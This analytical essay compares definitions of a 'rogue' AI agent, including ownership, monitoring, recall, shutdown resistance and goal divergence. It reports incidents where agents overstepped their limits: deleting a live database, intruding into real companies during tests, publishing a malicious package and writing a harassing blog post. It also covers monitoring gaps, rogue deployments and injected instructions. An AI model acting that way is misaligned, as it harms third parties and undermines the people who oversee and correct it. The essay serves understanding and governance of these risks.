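# What makes an AI agent rogue? Five competing criteria compared

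## What do people mean when they call an AI agent rogue?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, and people loosely call it rogue when it escapes the control of those responsible for it or departs from their intentions. AI researchers, security companies and newspapers all use the term, but they disagree about what it means. Some apply it to an agent that nobody admits is theirs, that nobody is monitoring or that nobody can shut down permanently. Others reserve it for an agent that resists attempts to stop it, or that pursues something its operators never wanted. An agent can fit one of these descriptions and none of the others, so two people may agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether the agent was rogue.

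### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI model that runs with tools and permissions, so that it can take many steps towards a task without a person approving each one. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent asked to move a meeting reads the calendar, writes to the people invited, waits for their replies and books the new room. According to *Focus on Agents*, part of Google's security guidance, the model receives standing instructions about what it may do, the user's request, and background material such as recently opened documents. It uses these to make a plan, calls a tool such as an email program, reads the result, revises the plan and repeats the process. Google notes that the more an agent can do on its own, the worse the consequences when someone manipulates it or its plan goes wrong.

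*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in much the same way, as systems that plan, act and pursue goals autonomously. The Associated Press's 2026 stylebook has a slightly different emphasis, describing an agent as acting on behalf of a person or institution, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). This is the older sense of the word, as in "estate agent", and it raises the question of who the person or institution is.

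Suppose a dental practice hires a local IT firm to set up an agent that manages its appointments. The firm takes a model from a large AI laboratory, connects it to the practice's calendar and email, and instructs it to fill cancelled slots. The laboratory is the developer because it trained the model. The IT firm is the deployer because it started the agent and gave it its task. The practice is the owner because it is responsible for the agent and has the right to direct it. If the practice's receptionist had set up the agent, the practice would be both deployer and owner, which is common. A patient who writes in to change an appointment is a user, who can make requests but is not responsible for what the agent does with them.

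Real cases tend to involve more parties. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts an incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a test copy of the company's systems when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a key to PocketOS's cloud hosting account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the volume that contained the live database. Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor had built the coding tool around it, PocketOS was running the tool, and the rental businesses depended on the data. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls what usually follows "accountability laundering". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes her describing a shell game in which designer, deployer, corporate client and end user can each say that nobody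 yet knows who is responsible.

### How the word spread in 2026

People talked about rogue AI before 2026, but it made headlines that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic soon reported unauthorised access by its own systems (Newport, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*), and by early September three large laboratories had admitted to break-ins by their models (Furze, 2026, *Rogue AI*). Fortune (2026) wrote of "rogue agent behavior" after researchers traced further activity to, among other places, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Members of the US Congress introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which according to GovTech would require AI companies to create a single point of access for shutting their AI down.

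Objections came almost as fast. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismissed the word as an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. By October the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, had lost count of the stories about agents "going rogue". Navaroli cited an Associated Press warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

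Some of this dispute is more about the definition of "rogue" than about the machines. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes several experts on the July incident, two of whom disagree about whether the word applies. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had not gone rogue, because "it was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that it was definitely rogue, in the sense that an instruction to solve a task had turned into something clearly unintended. Neither thought that the agent had developed malice. For Woodward, an agent that is still working on its assigned task is not rogue, whatever methods it uses. Hobbhahn also considers the methods, and hacking another company was not an acceptable one.

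### Definitions in use

The most common idea in print is that a rogue agent has crossed a boundary. The Week (2026) describes it as an agent that has slipped its intended limits, through a bug or a gap in its safety training, and has begun using its tools for purposes its creators never approved. Envisioning's *Rogue AI* (2026), a glossary entry, starts from the same idea and lists three forms of it: evading oversight, pursuing unauthorised objectives, or resisting shutdown. Any one of these is enough, so the definition includes both an agent that blocks its own shutdown to finish exactly the job its deployer wanted and an agent that does the wrong job but stops as soon as anyone tries to shut it down.

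Google applies the word to actions rather than agents. It defines a "rogue action" as any unintended action by an agent, whether caused by accident or attack. In its example of an accident, an agent emails the wrong "Mike" and so shares private data. In its example of an attack, a rule hidden in a calendar invitation makes the agent open the front door when the user says an unrelated keyword. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for companies, describes a rogue action slightly differently, as an operation out of line with the user's intent. Both definitions are broad enough that any agent in regular use will probably take a rogue action eventually.

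Security specialists use a stricter definition. In December 2025, OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents with "Rogue Agents" as the tenth entry. The launch announcement, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". *Rogue agents*, a training course from the software security company Snyk, gives a fuller definition: malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and behave harmfully, deceptively or parasitically towards the people and other agents around them. The entry covers what happens after an agent starts to deviate, and other entries cover the attack that may have caused it.

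Snyk illustrates this with a fictional agent called Indexer, whose job is to read documents from approved folders and keep a company's search index up to date. Indexer processes a page that looks like an old internal memo, which recommends broad coverage and describes reader engagement as the best sign of value. It takes this as guidance for its own task and starts following links out of the approved folders. Other agents come to rely on the larger index. Indexer then begins to mark rarely opened documents as irrelevant, including security advisories, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability because the search no longer finds it. Investigators find no break-in or policy breach. Each action was within Indexer's permissions, and its departure from its purpose is visible only when someone looks at the actions together.

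The example is good, but it doesn't fit the launch announcement well, since Indexer conceals nothing. Snyk's real-life parallel fits even less well. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update left one server running code from 2003. Snyk points out that there was no outside attacker. Nothing was malicious or compromised, so a strict reading of the OWASP wording would exclude the case.

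Trend Micro, another security company, goes by interests. Rogue AI, in its definition, acts against the interests of its creators, its users or humanity in general, and comes in three types:

- Malicious rogues are AI systems that attackers install on other people's computers. A small language model that arrives disguised as a system update and searches the victim's emails for anything valuable is one of Trend Micro's examples.
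- Accidental rogues result from human error or the limits of the technology, as when an internal help chatbot answers a question about careers with colleagues' salaries.
- Subverted rogues are legitimate systems that an attacker has turned to other ends, for instance by slipping instructions into the text they read.

On this account, a malicious rogue does exactly what its deployer designed it to do, and is rogue only from the victim's point of view. The definition also names three parties whose interests can conflict. A model that refuses to help a fraudster is acting against its user's interests, but nobody wants to call that rogue. The lower limit of the category is also unclear. Trend Micro's first article counts hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce, among the bad responses of accidental rogues, but its follow-up excludes them as too common to qualify.

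In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". A system can meet this definition without ever causing harm. Bengio argues that an AI smarter than all humans and setting its own goals would meet it unless those goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Without such a guarantee, he argues, catastrophic harm cannot be ruled out, though it may not follow.

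An AI can meet Bengio's definition without disobeying anyone. In the simplest route to catastrophe he describes, a person who wants to kill a great many people builds an AI to do it, and that AI would be following its instructions. An agent that escapes from a laboratory and vandalises a few websites would not qualify, because it is not powerful enough. Bengio wrote in 2023 that systems dangerous enough to qualify did not yet exist.

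Two test cases show how much these definitions differ. In the first, an agent faithfully carries out a fraud for the criminal who deployed it. In the second, an honest agent sends private data to the wrong person by mistake.

| Definition | Mark of a rogue agent | Faithful agent of a fraudster | Honest agent, wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | An unintended action | Not rogue | Rogue action |
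| OWASP, in Snyk's wording | Malicious or compromised, and outside its function or scope | Unclear: malicious, but on task | Not rogue |
| Trend Micro | Acts against creators, users or humanity | Rogue (malicious type) | Rogue (accidental type) |
| Bengio | Could cause a catastrophe | Only if powerful enough | Only if powerful enough |

### Five criteria

None of the four definitions in the table mentions an owner, a monitor or a means of recall, though much of the argument in 2026 was about these. Crawford complained that nobody would answer for the systems. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American he was struck that OpenAI had apparently not been checking its agent's actions as a connected sequence. The Kill Switch Act dealt with whether an agent could be stopped at all. Researchers' terms for related worries include "rogue deployment", a running copy of a model to which its developer's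 safety measures do not apply, and "loss of control", in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people have little or no prospect of regaining it.

Between them, the published definitions and the public complaints yield five candidate criteria:

1. An agent is rogue if nobody can identify a person or organisation that answers for it and has the right to direct it.
2. An agent is rogue if nobody, and no system that would alert somebody, is actually examining what it does, even if it leaves complete logs.
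3. An agent is rogue if nobody can stop every running copy of it and keep it from starting again.
4. An agent is rogue if it acts in a way that prevents or delays its being stopped.
5. An agent is rogue if it is pursuing an outcome that its deployer did not intend and would reject.

The list omits Bengio's notion of an agent's capacity for catastrophe because it concerns how much damage the agent could do, not whether anyone controls it. An agent that meets any of the five criteria could also have this capacity.

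Ownership, monitoring and recall depend on the arrangements around an agent, while shutdown resistance and goal divergence depend on what the agent does or aims at. An agent's status under the first three criteria can therefore change while its model, instructions and behaviour stay the same. If the dental practice in the earlier example closes and nobody takes over its affairs, an agent that keeps sending appointment reminders from a prepaid account has lost its owner. If the one employee who reads its activity reports goes on holiday, it is unmonitored until she returns. If the IT firm loses the password to the account where a second copy runs, nobody can recall that copy.

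The division is not exact. An agent can alter the arrangements around it by disabling its monitor, or by copying itself so that recall becomes impossible. Goal divergence depends partly on the deployer, who may change their mind and leave an unchanged agent pursuing last month's aim. Still, the division affects what counts as evidence. Someone can find out whether an agent has an owner by asking around and looking at contracts. Its goals are harder to establish. Trend Micro argues that modern systems are too complex for anyone to inspect the mechanism behind a given action, so the best available measure is to observe behaviour, but the same behaviour can be compatible with several different aims.

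It also affects how far the critics' complaint about anthropomorphism applies. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex whom Ahmed quotes, objects that language like "going rogue" makes the problem of control harder than it already is. His objection has some force against the fifth criterion, which involves an agent pursuing things, and perhaps against the fourth. It has very little force against the other three, because saying, for example, that nobody is monitoring a program doesn't attribute human traits to it.

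### How to test a criterion

A condition is necessary for something if that thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the condition guarantees that thing. Being a rectangle is necessary but not sufficient for being a square, since many rectangles are not squares.

Here we are interested in danger, meaning a serious prospect of harm. A single dangerous agent with a known owner would show that lacking an identifiable owner is not necessary for danger. That agent would be a false negative, because it is dangerous but the criterion misses it. A harmless agent with no identifiable owner would be a false positive, and would show that lacking an owner is not sufficient for danger. Knight Capital's trading program was not an AI agent, but it illustrates a false negative. Everyone knew whose program it was, and in Snyk's account the losses grew faster than people could stop them, even though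 the software did not resist. The ownership and shutdown criteria would both have missed it.

A criterion can fail both tests and still be useful, as a smoke alarm is, if its errors are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on how many agents are dangerous. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 agents are dangerous, and that a criterion flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. It then flags about 100 harmless agents along with the 9 dangerous ones, so roughly 92 per cent of its flags are wrong. A company that uses the criterion to choose which agents to examine first can tolerate that error rate, but a regulator that ordered the immediate shutdown of every flagged agent would stop about eleven harmless agents for each dangerous one.

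## Is an agent rogue when no owner can be identified?

People who call an AI agent ownerless may mean that its owner is hiding or has abandoned it, that somebody built it to have no owner, or that it has escaped from a known owner. The ownership criterion fits some of these cases better than others.

### Four kinds of ownerless agent

An agent can have an owner even when nobody can identify them. Someone who registers an agent under an invented name and pays for it anonymously can still change its instructions or switch it off at any moment, though nobody else can reach that person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect many owners to want to stay hidden, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does and so has a reason to prefer that its actions be hard to trace. They also point out that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier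 than stealing a person's identity.

An abandoned agent once had an owner but no longer has one. One example is the dental practice's reminder agent, which is still running after the practice has closed. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects stories from the web, emails them to paying subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the newsletter would keep running as before. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, warned in The Atlantic in 2024 that forgotten agents could build up like space junk, still following old instructions after circumstances had changed.

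Some people want agents to have no owner. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an economic system for agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single institution controls. It starts from the premise that software has no legal status, so an agent can't use a bank or enter a binding agreement unless a legal entity sponsors it, and even a shell company depends on human directors or beneficiaries. Fagan describes how anonymous payments could remove that dependence. The agent would collect money at a cryptocurrency address that nobody can connect to a person and spend it on its own upkeep. Neither work reports on an existing agent that covers its own costs.

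Company law may offer another route. Fagan, drawing on the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, explains that a person could form a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Whether the company could lawfully continue is uncertain. The US Uniform Limited Liability Company Act provides for dissolution after 90 days without members, but Fagan doesn't read that limit as mandatory, and New York's statute lets the company's own agreement set the period. According to an essay from AI and Faith, Argentina's president has proposed legislation for "non-human corporations", which would let agents run companies, own assets and hire staff without human shareholders. Such a company would have no owner, but a court could presumably still identify it and find its assets.

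An agent that escapes may have a known owner. OpenAI still owned the agent that broke into Hugging Face, so that agent was not rogue by the ownership criterion.

However, a runaway can become untraceable. Fagan describes code that moves from a company's own server to the cloud through an automated upload or a backup service, after which it may be impossible to connect it with the company. Agents can also create other agents without anyone asking them to. Fagan discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that nobody owns agents created this way, since no human gave the instruction to create them.

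### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to take part in every code contribution, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change would have. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent then went through his past contributions, built a story about hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. It published the roughly 1,100-word result on its own blog.

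For days nobody knew whose agent it was. It ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, which had come out a couple of weeks earlier. Records from GitHub, where matplotlib's maintainers review code, showed activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. He asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and said they could contact him anonymously. The agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took its side, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's post rather than his.

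The operator let the agent run for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about the work, and then mostly left it alone. When it reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent passed on the criticism that followed, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally.

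The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to be an asshole. The agent may have written some of the lines itself, because OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added.

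Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. His estimates depend partly on an account he couldn't verify. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. According to a farewell on the agent's profile, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the server, so the agent's internal files could not be recovered.

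The ownership criterion is hard to apply to MJ Rathbun, which had an owner throughout. The owner could have stopped the agent on the first day, but Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to do so. If an agent is rogue when outsiders cannot reach its owner, MJ Rathbun was rogue for six days and then ceased to be, although nothing about the agent had changed. If it is rogue when outsiders cannot name its owner, MJ Rathbun was probably still rogue when the operator deleted it. Even whether an owner can be identified is a matter of degree, since Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them.

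### What a known owner is good for

The main argument for the criterion is that most of the ways a society deals with harmful conduct require a person who can be identified. During those six days, Shambaugh had nobody to warn, sue or ask to switch the agent off, unless he could persuade GitHub or an AI company to act without the owner's help. An owner who expects to stay hidden also has less reason to be careful.

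Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars withdrew the article, its reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. Shambaugh regards this as the system working. Having a known publisher did not make the quotations any less false, but it meant that somebody could retract them.

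Arbel and colleagues show how much harder this becomes when many agents are involved. In their example, set in 2030, a householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out a group of small agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. A court can't consider whether anyone was negligent until somebody works out which agent acted and who sent it.

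Fagan also argues that having no owner could give agents an economic advantage that helps them spread. An automated tax-preparation service with no traceable owner might pay no tax itself, so it could charge less than competitors that did. Customers who didn't care which they used would then move to the ownerless service.

Governments' responses to an attack can also depend on whom they believe is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND, an American research institute, ran four times. Participants played senior national security officials advising the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they believed the attack had come from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or another source, so they stressed the need to attribute it quickly.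 Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate. They said that if a rogue agent was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the attack had spread through so many systems. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

In this exercise, "a rogue AI agent" was one possible culprit, alongside China and terrorists. This is close to the ownership criterion, since an attack by an agent that China had sent would presumably have been attributed to China. But the participants were pessimistic about rogue agents because of how far the attack had spread, and an agent with a known owner could spread just as far. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know in a crisis than of how dangerous ownerless agents are.

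### Proposals for finding or supplying an owner

Some legal scholars would assign an owner to any agent that lacks one, and others would try to keep agents from operating without one.

Fagan would use old property rules to assign owners. Accession gives a new thing to whoever owns the thing it is most closely connected with, so a calf belongs to the cow's owner. Suppose a company called Parent builds an agent, Orphan AI, to search patent records for gaps that new inventions could fill, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI sets up a business and sells medical software based on discoveries it never reported. Fagan accepts that the comparison with the calf is imperfect, because a calf needs its mother while this business could run indefinitely without Parent. One could argue that something so independent should keep what it earns. But Fagan concludes that Parent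 should own the business, because a company that couldn't keep what its agents produced would invest less in building them. The law could also hold Parent strictly liable for any harm.

If nobody can trace an agent to its creator, who owns it depends on where it is. An agent on a server that only one company uses would go to that company, much as wild bees go to the owner of the land. An agent on cloud servers is more like an animal roaming open country, which belongs to whoever captures it first. Under this rule, known as first possession, Fagan would award the agent to the first party to decrypt its code and take control. Amazon wouldn't own an agent just because it was on Amazon's machines, since Amazon did nothing to attract it, doesn't control it and has no special reason to improve it. Fagan's approach would require a change in the law, which currently prohibits breaking into accounts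 in this way.

First possession only works for agents worth owning. Nobody would spend a fortune decrypting a phishing program to own it, so for malicious agents that are good at hiding, Fagan proposes that a government or charity pay a bounty to the first person to capture or eliminate the agent. Fagan sees no advantage in declaring such agents government property, because the government would still have to catch them before it could control them, and without competitors it might be slow to do so.

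A bounty large enough to attract hunters might also tempt people to release ownerless agents and then "find" them. If new owners inherited liability for harm an agent had already done, few people would want to capture one that had caused harm, but if new owners weren't liable, the victims would still have nobody to claim from.

Shruti Rajagopalan argues against making the agent itself a legal person to avoid having to find an owner, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, among them Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace, but an agent may act with no such human behind it. Rajagopalan tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability,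 negligence and strict liability against different deployments, and finds that each fails when no developer or deployer can be identified, because nobody is there to bear responsibility. Personhood alone would give a plaintiff a defendant to name, but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop. Rajagopalan would rather borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and driverless cars, which make a human answerable through registration, financial responsibility, traceability and a power to suspend the activity.

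Under maritime law, the authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue the ship itself, so there is always a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that a form of personhood could make an agent that outlives its creator answerable in the same way. This seems too optimistic, because an arrested ship stays in harbour and can be sold to pay the claims against it, whereas an agent may own nothing and exist in many copies.

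Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying an agent. Thin identity connects an agent's actions to a human whom the law can hold responsible. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that any penalty falls on the right one. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter them. When agents can copy, split and merge, it is very hard to know which situation applies.

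Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new type of company that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. An agent could act for the company only by presenting a digital key, and it could issue limited passes to other agents, for example to spend up to $100. Investigators could trace any signed action through the passes to the company and its owner, which would establish thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone imposing it, because agents controlling an A-corp's money and computing power would have good reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would go broke.

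Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps as an incentive to join, and Werbach's *Agents, Inc* includes the same incentive in a plan for registering agents. This won't attract people who are determined to hide, and Arbel and colleagues think it may eventually be prudent to make A-corps compulsory for capable agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how a compulsory system might deal with missing owners. Its registry would reject any agent whose ownership was ambiguous. An agent that later became detached from its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired or when it had gone too long without checking in, and every service covered by the system would then refuse it. This could shut abandoned agents out of much of the economy, but it would do less about an agent like MJ Rathbun unless blogs and code-sharing sites also required credentials.

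### Ownership and danger

An agent without an owner isn't necessarily dangerous. The dental practice's reminder agent and Fagan's newsletter are both false positives for this criterion. The worst the reminder agent is likely to do is send a few patients to a closed office. The newsletter's subscribers would still get their news, and the main harm would be lost tax revenue. Either agent could become harmful if it kept following outdated instructions, as Zittrain feared, but so could an agent with an inattentive owner.

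An agent can be rogue even when its owner is known. The owner of the coding agent that erased PocketOS's database was known, and so were the laboratories that admitted to break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026. Arbel and colleagues explain why a known owner is often not enough. The owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner with plenty of money can't predict everything an agent will do, and checking every step would cancel out the benefit of having one. They compare this with a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law may hold Walmart liable if the company ignored warning signs, but it must also be able to punish the employee, who knew about the plan and could have prevented the crime by not committing it.

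Defenders of the criterion can reply that ownership is meant to give people a reason to be careful and victims someone to claim from, not to measure danger. These are good reasons to insist on it even if many ownerless agents are harmless. Number plates do a similar job. They don't show whether a car is safe, but drivers as a group probably behave better because others can trace them.

On this view, requiring every agent to have a known owner could make agents safer overall, even though identifying a particular agent's owner would reveal little about the risk it posed. The size of the improvement depends on how owners respond to the rule. MJ Rathbun's operator might have written milder instructions under a real name, or might have given them no more thought. A known owner could also shorten an incident by giving people someone to contact, but this operator knew about the criticism and kept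 the agent running.

The criterion is most useful as a warning sign when an owner is hiding, because some people hide to do harm. Even then, it is a weak sign if almost everyone who runs an agent would prefer to be hard to trace, as Arbel and colleagues expect. It is least useful for runaway agents. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and copied itself across the internet, the criterion would not count it as rogue as long as the laboratory admitted owning it.

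## Is an agent rogue when nobody is monitoring it?

An agent is rogue by the monitoring criterion if the laboratory that owns it has no idea what it is doing, even if the laboratory admits to owning it.

Sometimes nobody can observe the agent. If the dental practice's IT firm loses access to the server where a second copy of the reminder agent runs, the firm can't see what that copy is sending. In other cases the agent keeps complete logs but nobody reads them, just as a shop may record everything on camera and watch the footage only after a burglary. A monitor can also look at an agent's actions and fail to notice a problem. This would have happened with Snyk's fictional Indexer if a monitor had checked its actions one at a time.

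Strictly, the criterion covers the copy that nobody can observe and the agent whose logs nobody reads, but not the agent whose monitor misses the problem. If it also covered failed monitoring, nobody could tell in advance whether an agent counted as monitored, because that would depend on whether the monitor caught whatever went wrong.

### Rogue deployments

In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) introduced the term "rogue deployment" for a copy of a model running without its developer's safety measures. He counts as a safety measure anything the developer applies to every copy to prevent harm, such as monitoring.

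The definition concerns the circumstances in which a model runs, whatever its aims. If someone steals a model and runs it in their own data centre, that is a rogue deployment even if the model does exactly what the thief asks. But if the thief monitors the model closely, the monitoring criterion would not count it as rogue. Defenders of the criterion could add that only monitoring for the agent's rightful owner counts, but they would then have to decide who the rightful owner is before they could say whether the agent was being monitored.

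METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the term more narrowly in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". The thief's copy doesn't fit this description well, because a human knows about it and wants it to run.

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and the companies gave it unpublished information about how they used them. It asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, whether they would try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. To measure ability, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. It judged willingness mainly by what agents had actually done, rating each incident by how far the agent had knowingly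 exceeded its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. The incidents came from published reports, private disclosures by the companies, and METR's own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. To assess the safeguards, it collected information about each company's monitoring, and one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors agents there.

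METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

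Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes this more strongly than METR does. He says models at all four companies have the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments in pursuit of their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It routinely found agents that deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task, or to look as if they had.

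The reassuring part of METR's conclusion depends on an active investigation, and a company investigates only when it suspects something. Several incidents later in 2026 show how long it can take a company to become suspicious.

### Anthropic's test intrusions

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July the company had found three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest from April.

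All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But the machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

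In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third intrusion, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the application was real and unrelated to the exercise.

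Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. The first search had missed a batch of runs, including one from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that the model had made the exercise impossible by giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which disabled the target. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the setup prevented it. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, obtained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model had used up its budget.

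Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed these agents' transcripts and network records more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped them find the problem sooner. Anthropic had deliberately run the tests without the monitoring it applies to released models, to measure what the models could do without that monitoring. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. PyPI's automatic checks had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned about it only from its own review.

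The test runs partly fit Shlegeris's definition of a rogue deployment because some of the developer's usual safety measures were missing, though the models had still gone through their normal safety training. The runs don't fit METR's definition because Anthropic started them itself.

After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At five minutes a transcript, reading 9.2 million of them would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. The intrusions themselves took about 10 to 34 hours of activity per run. Companies that monitor agents on this scale have to use other AI systems for most of the reading.

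### When the monitor is persuaded

In July Anthropic described the three intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic's prompt had told Claude at the start that it was in a simulation, and Claude had repeatedly written that it was. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the intrusions to two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

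For part of the evidence, Anthropic restarted the models at various points in the original transcripts and changed what they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped on its own in the original run, continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

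Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company cautioned that simulation results might not carry over to the real world. It found no sign that the models in the original incidents had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done.

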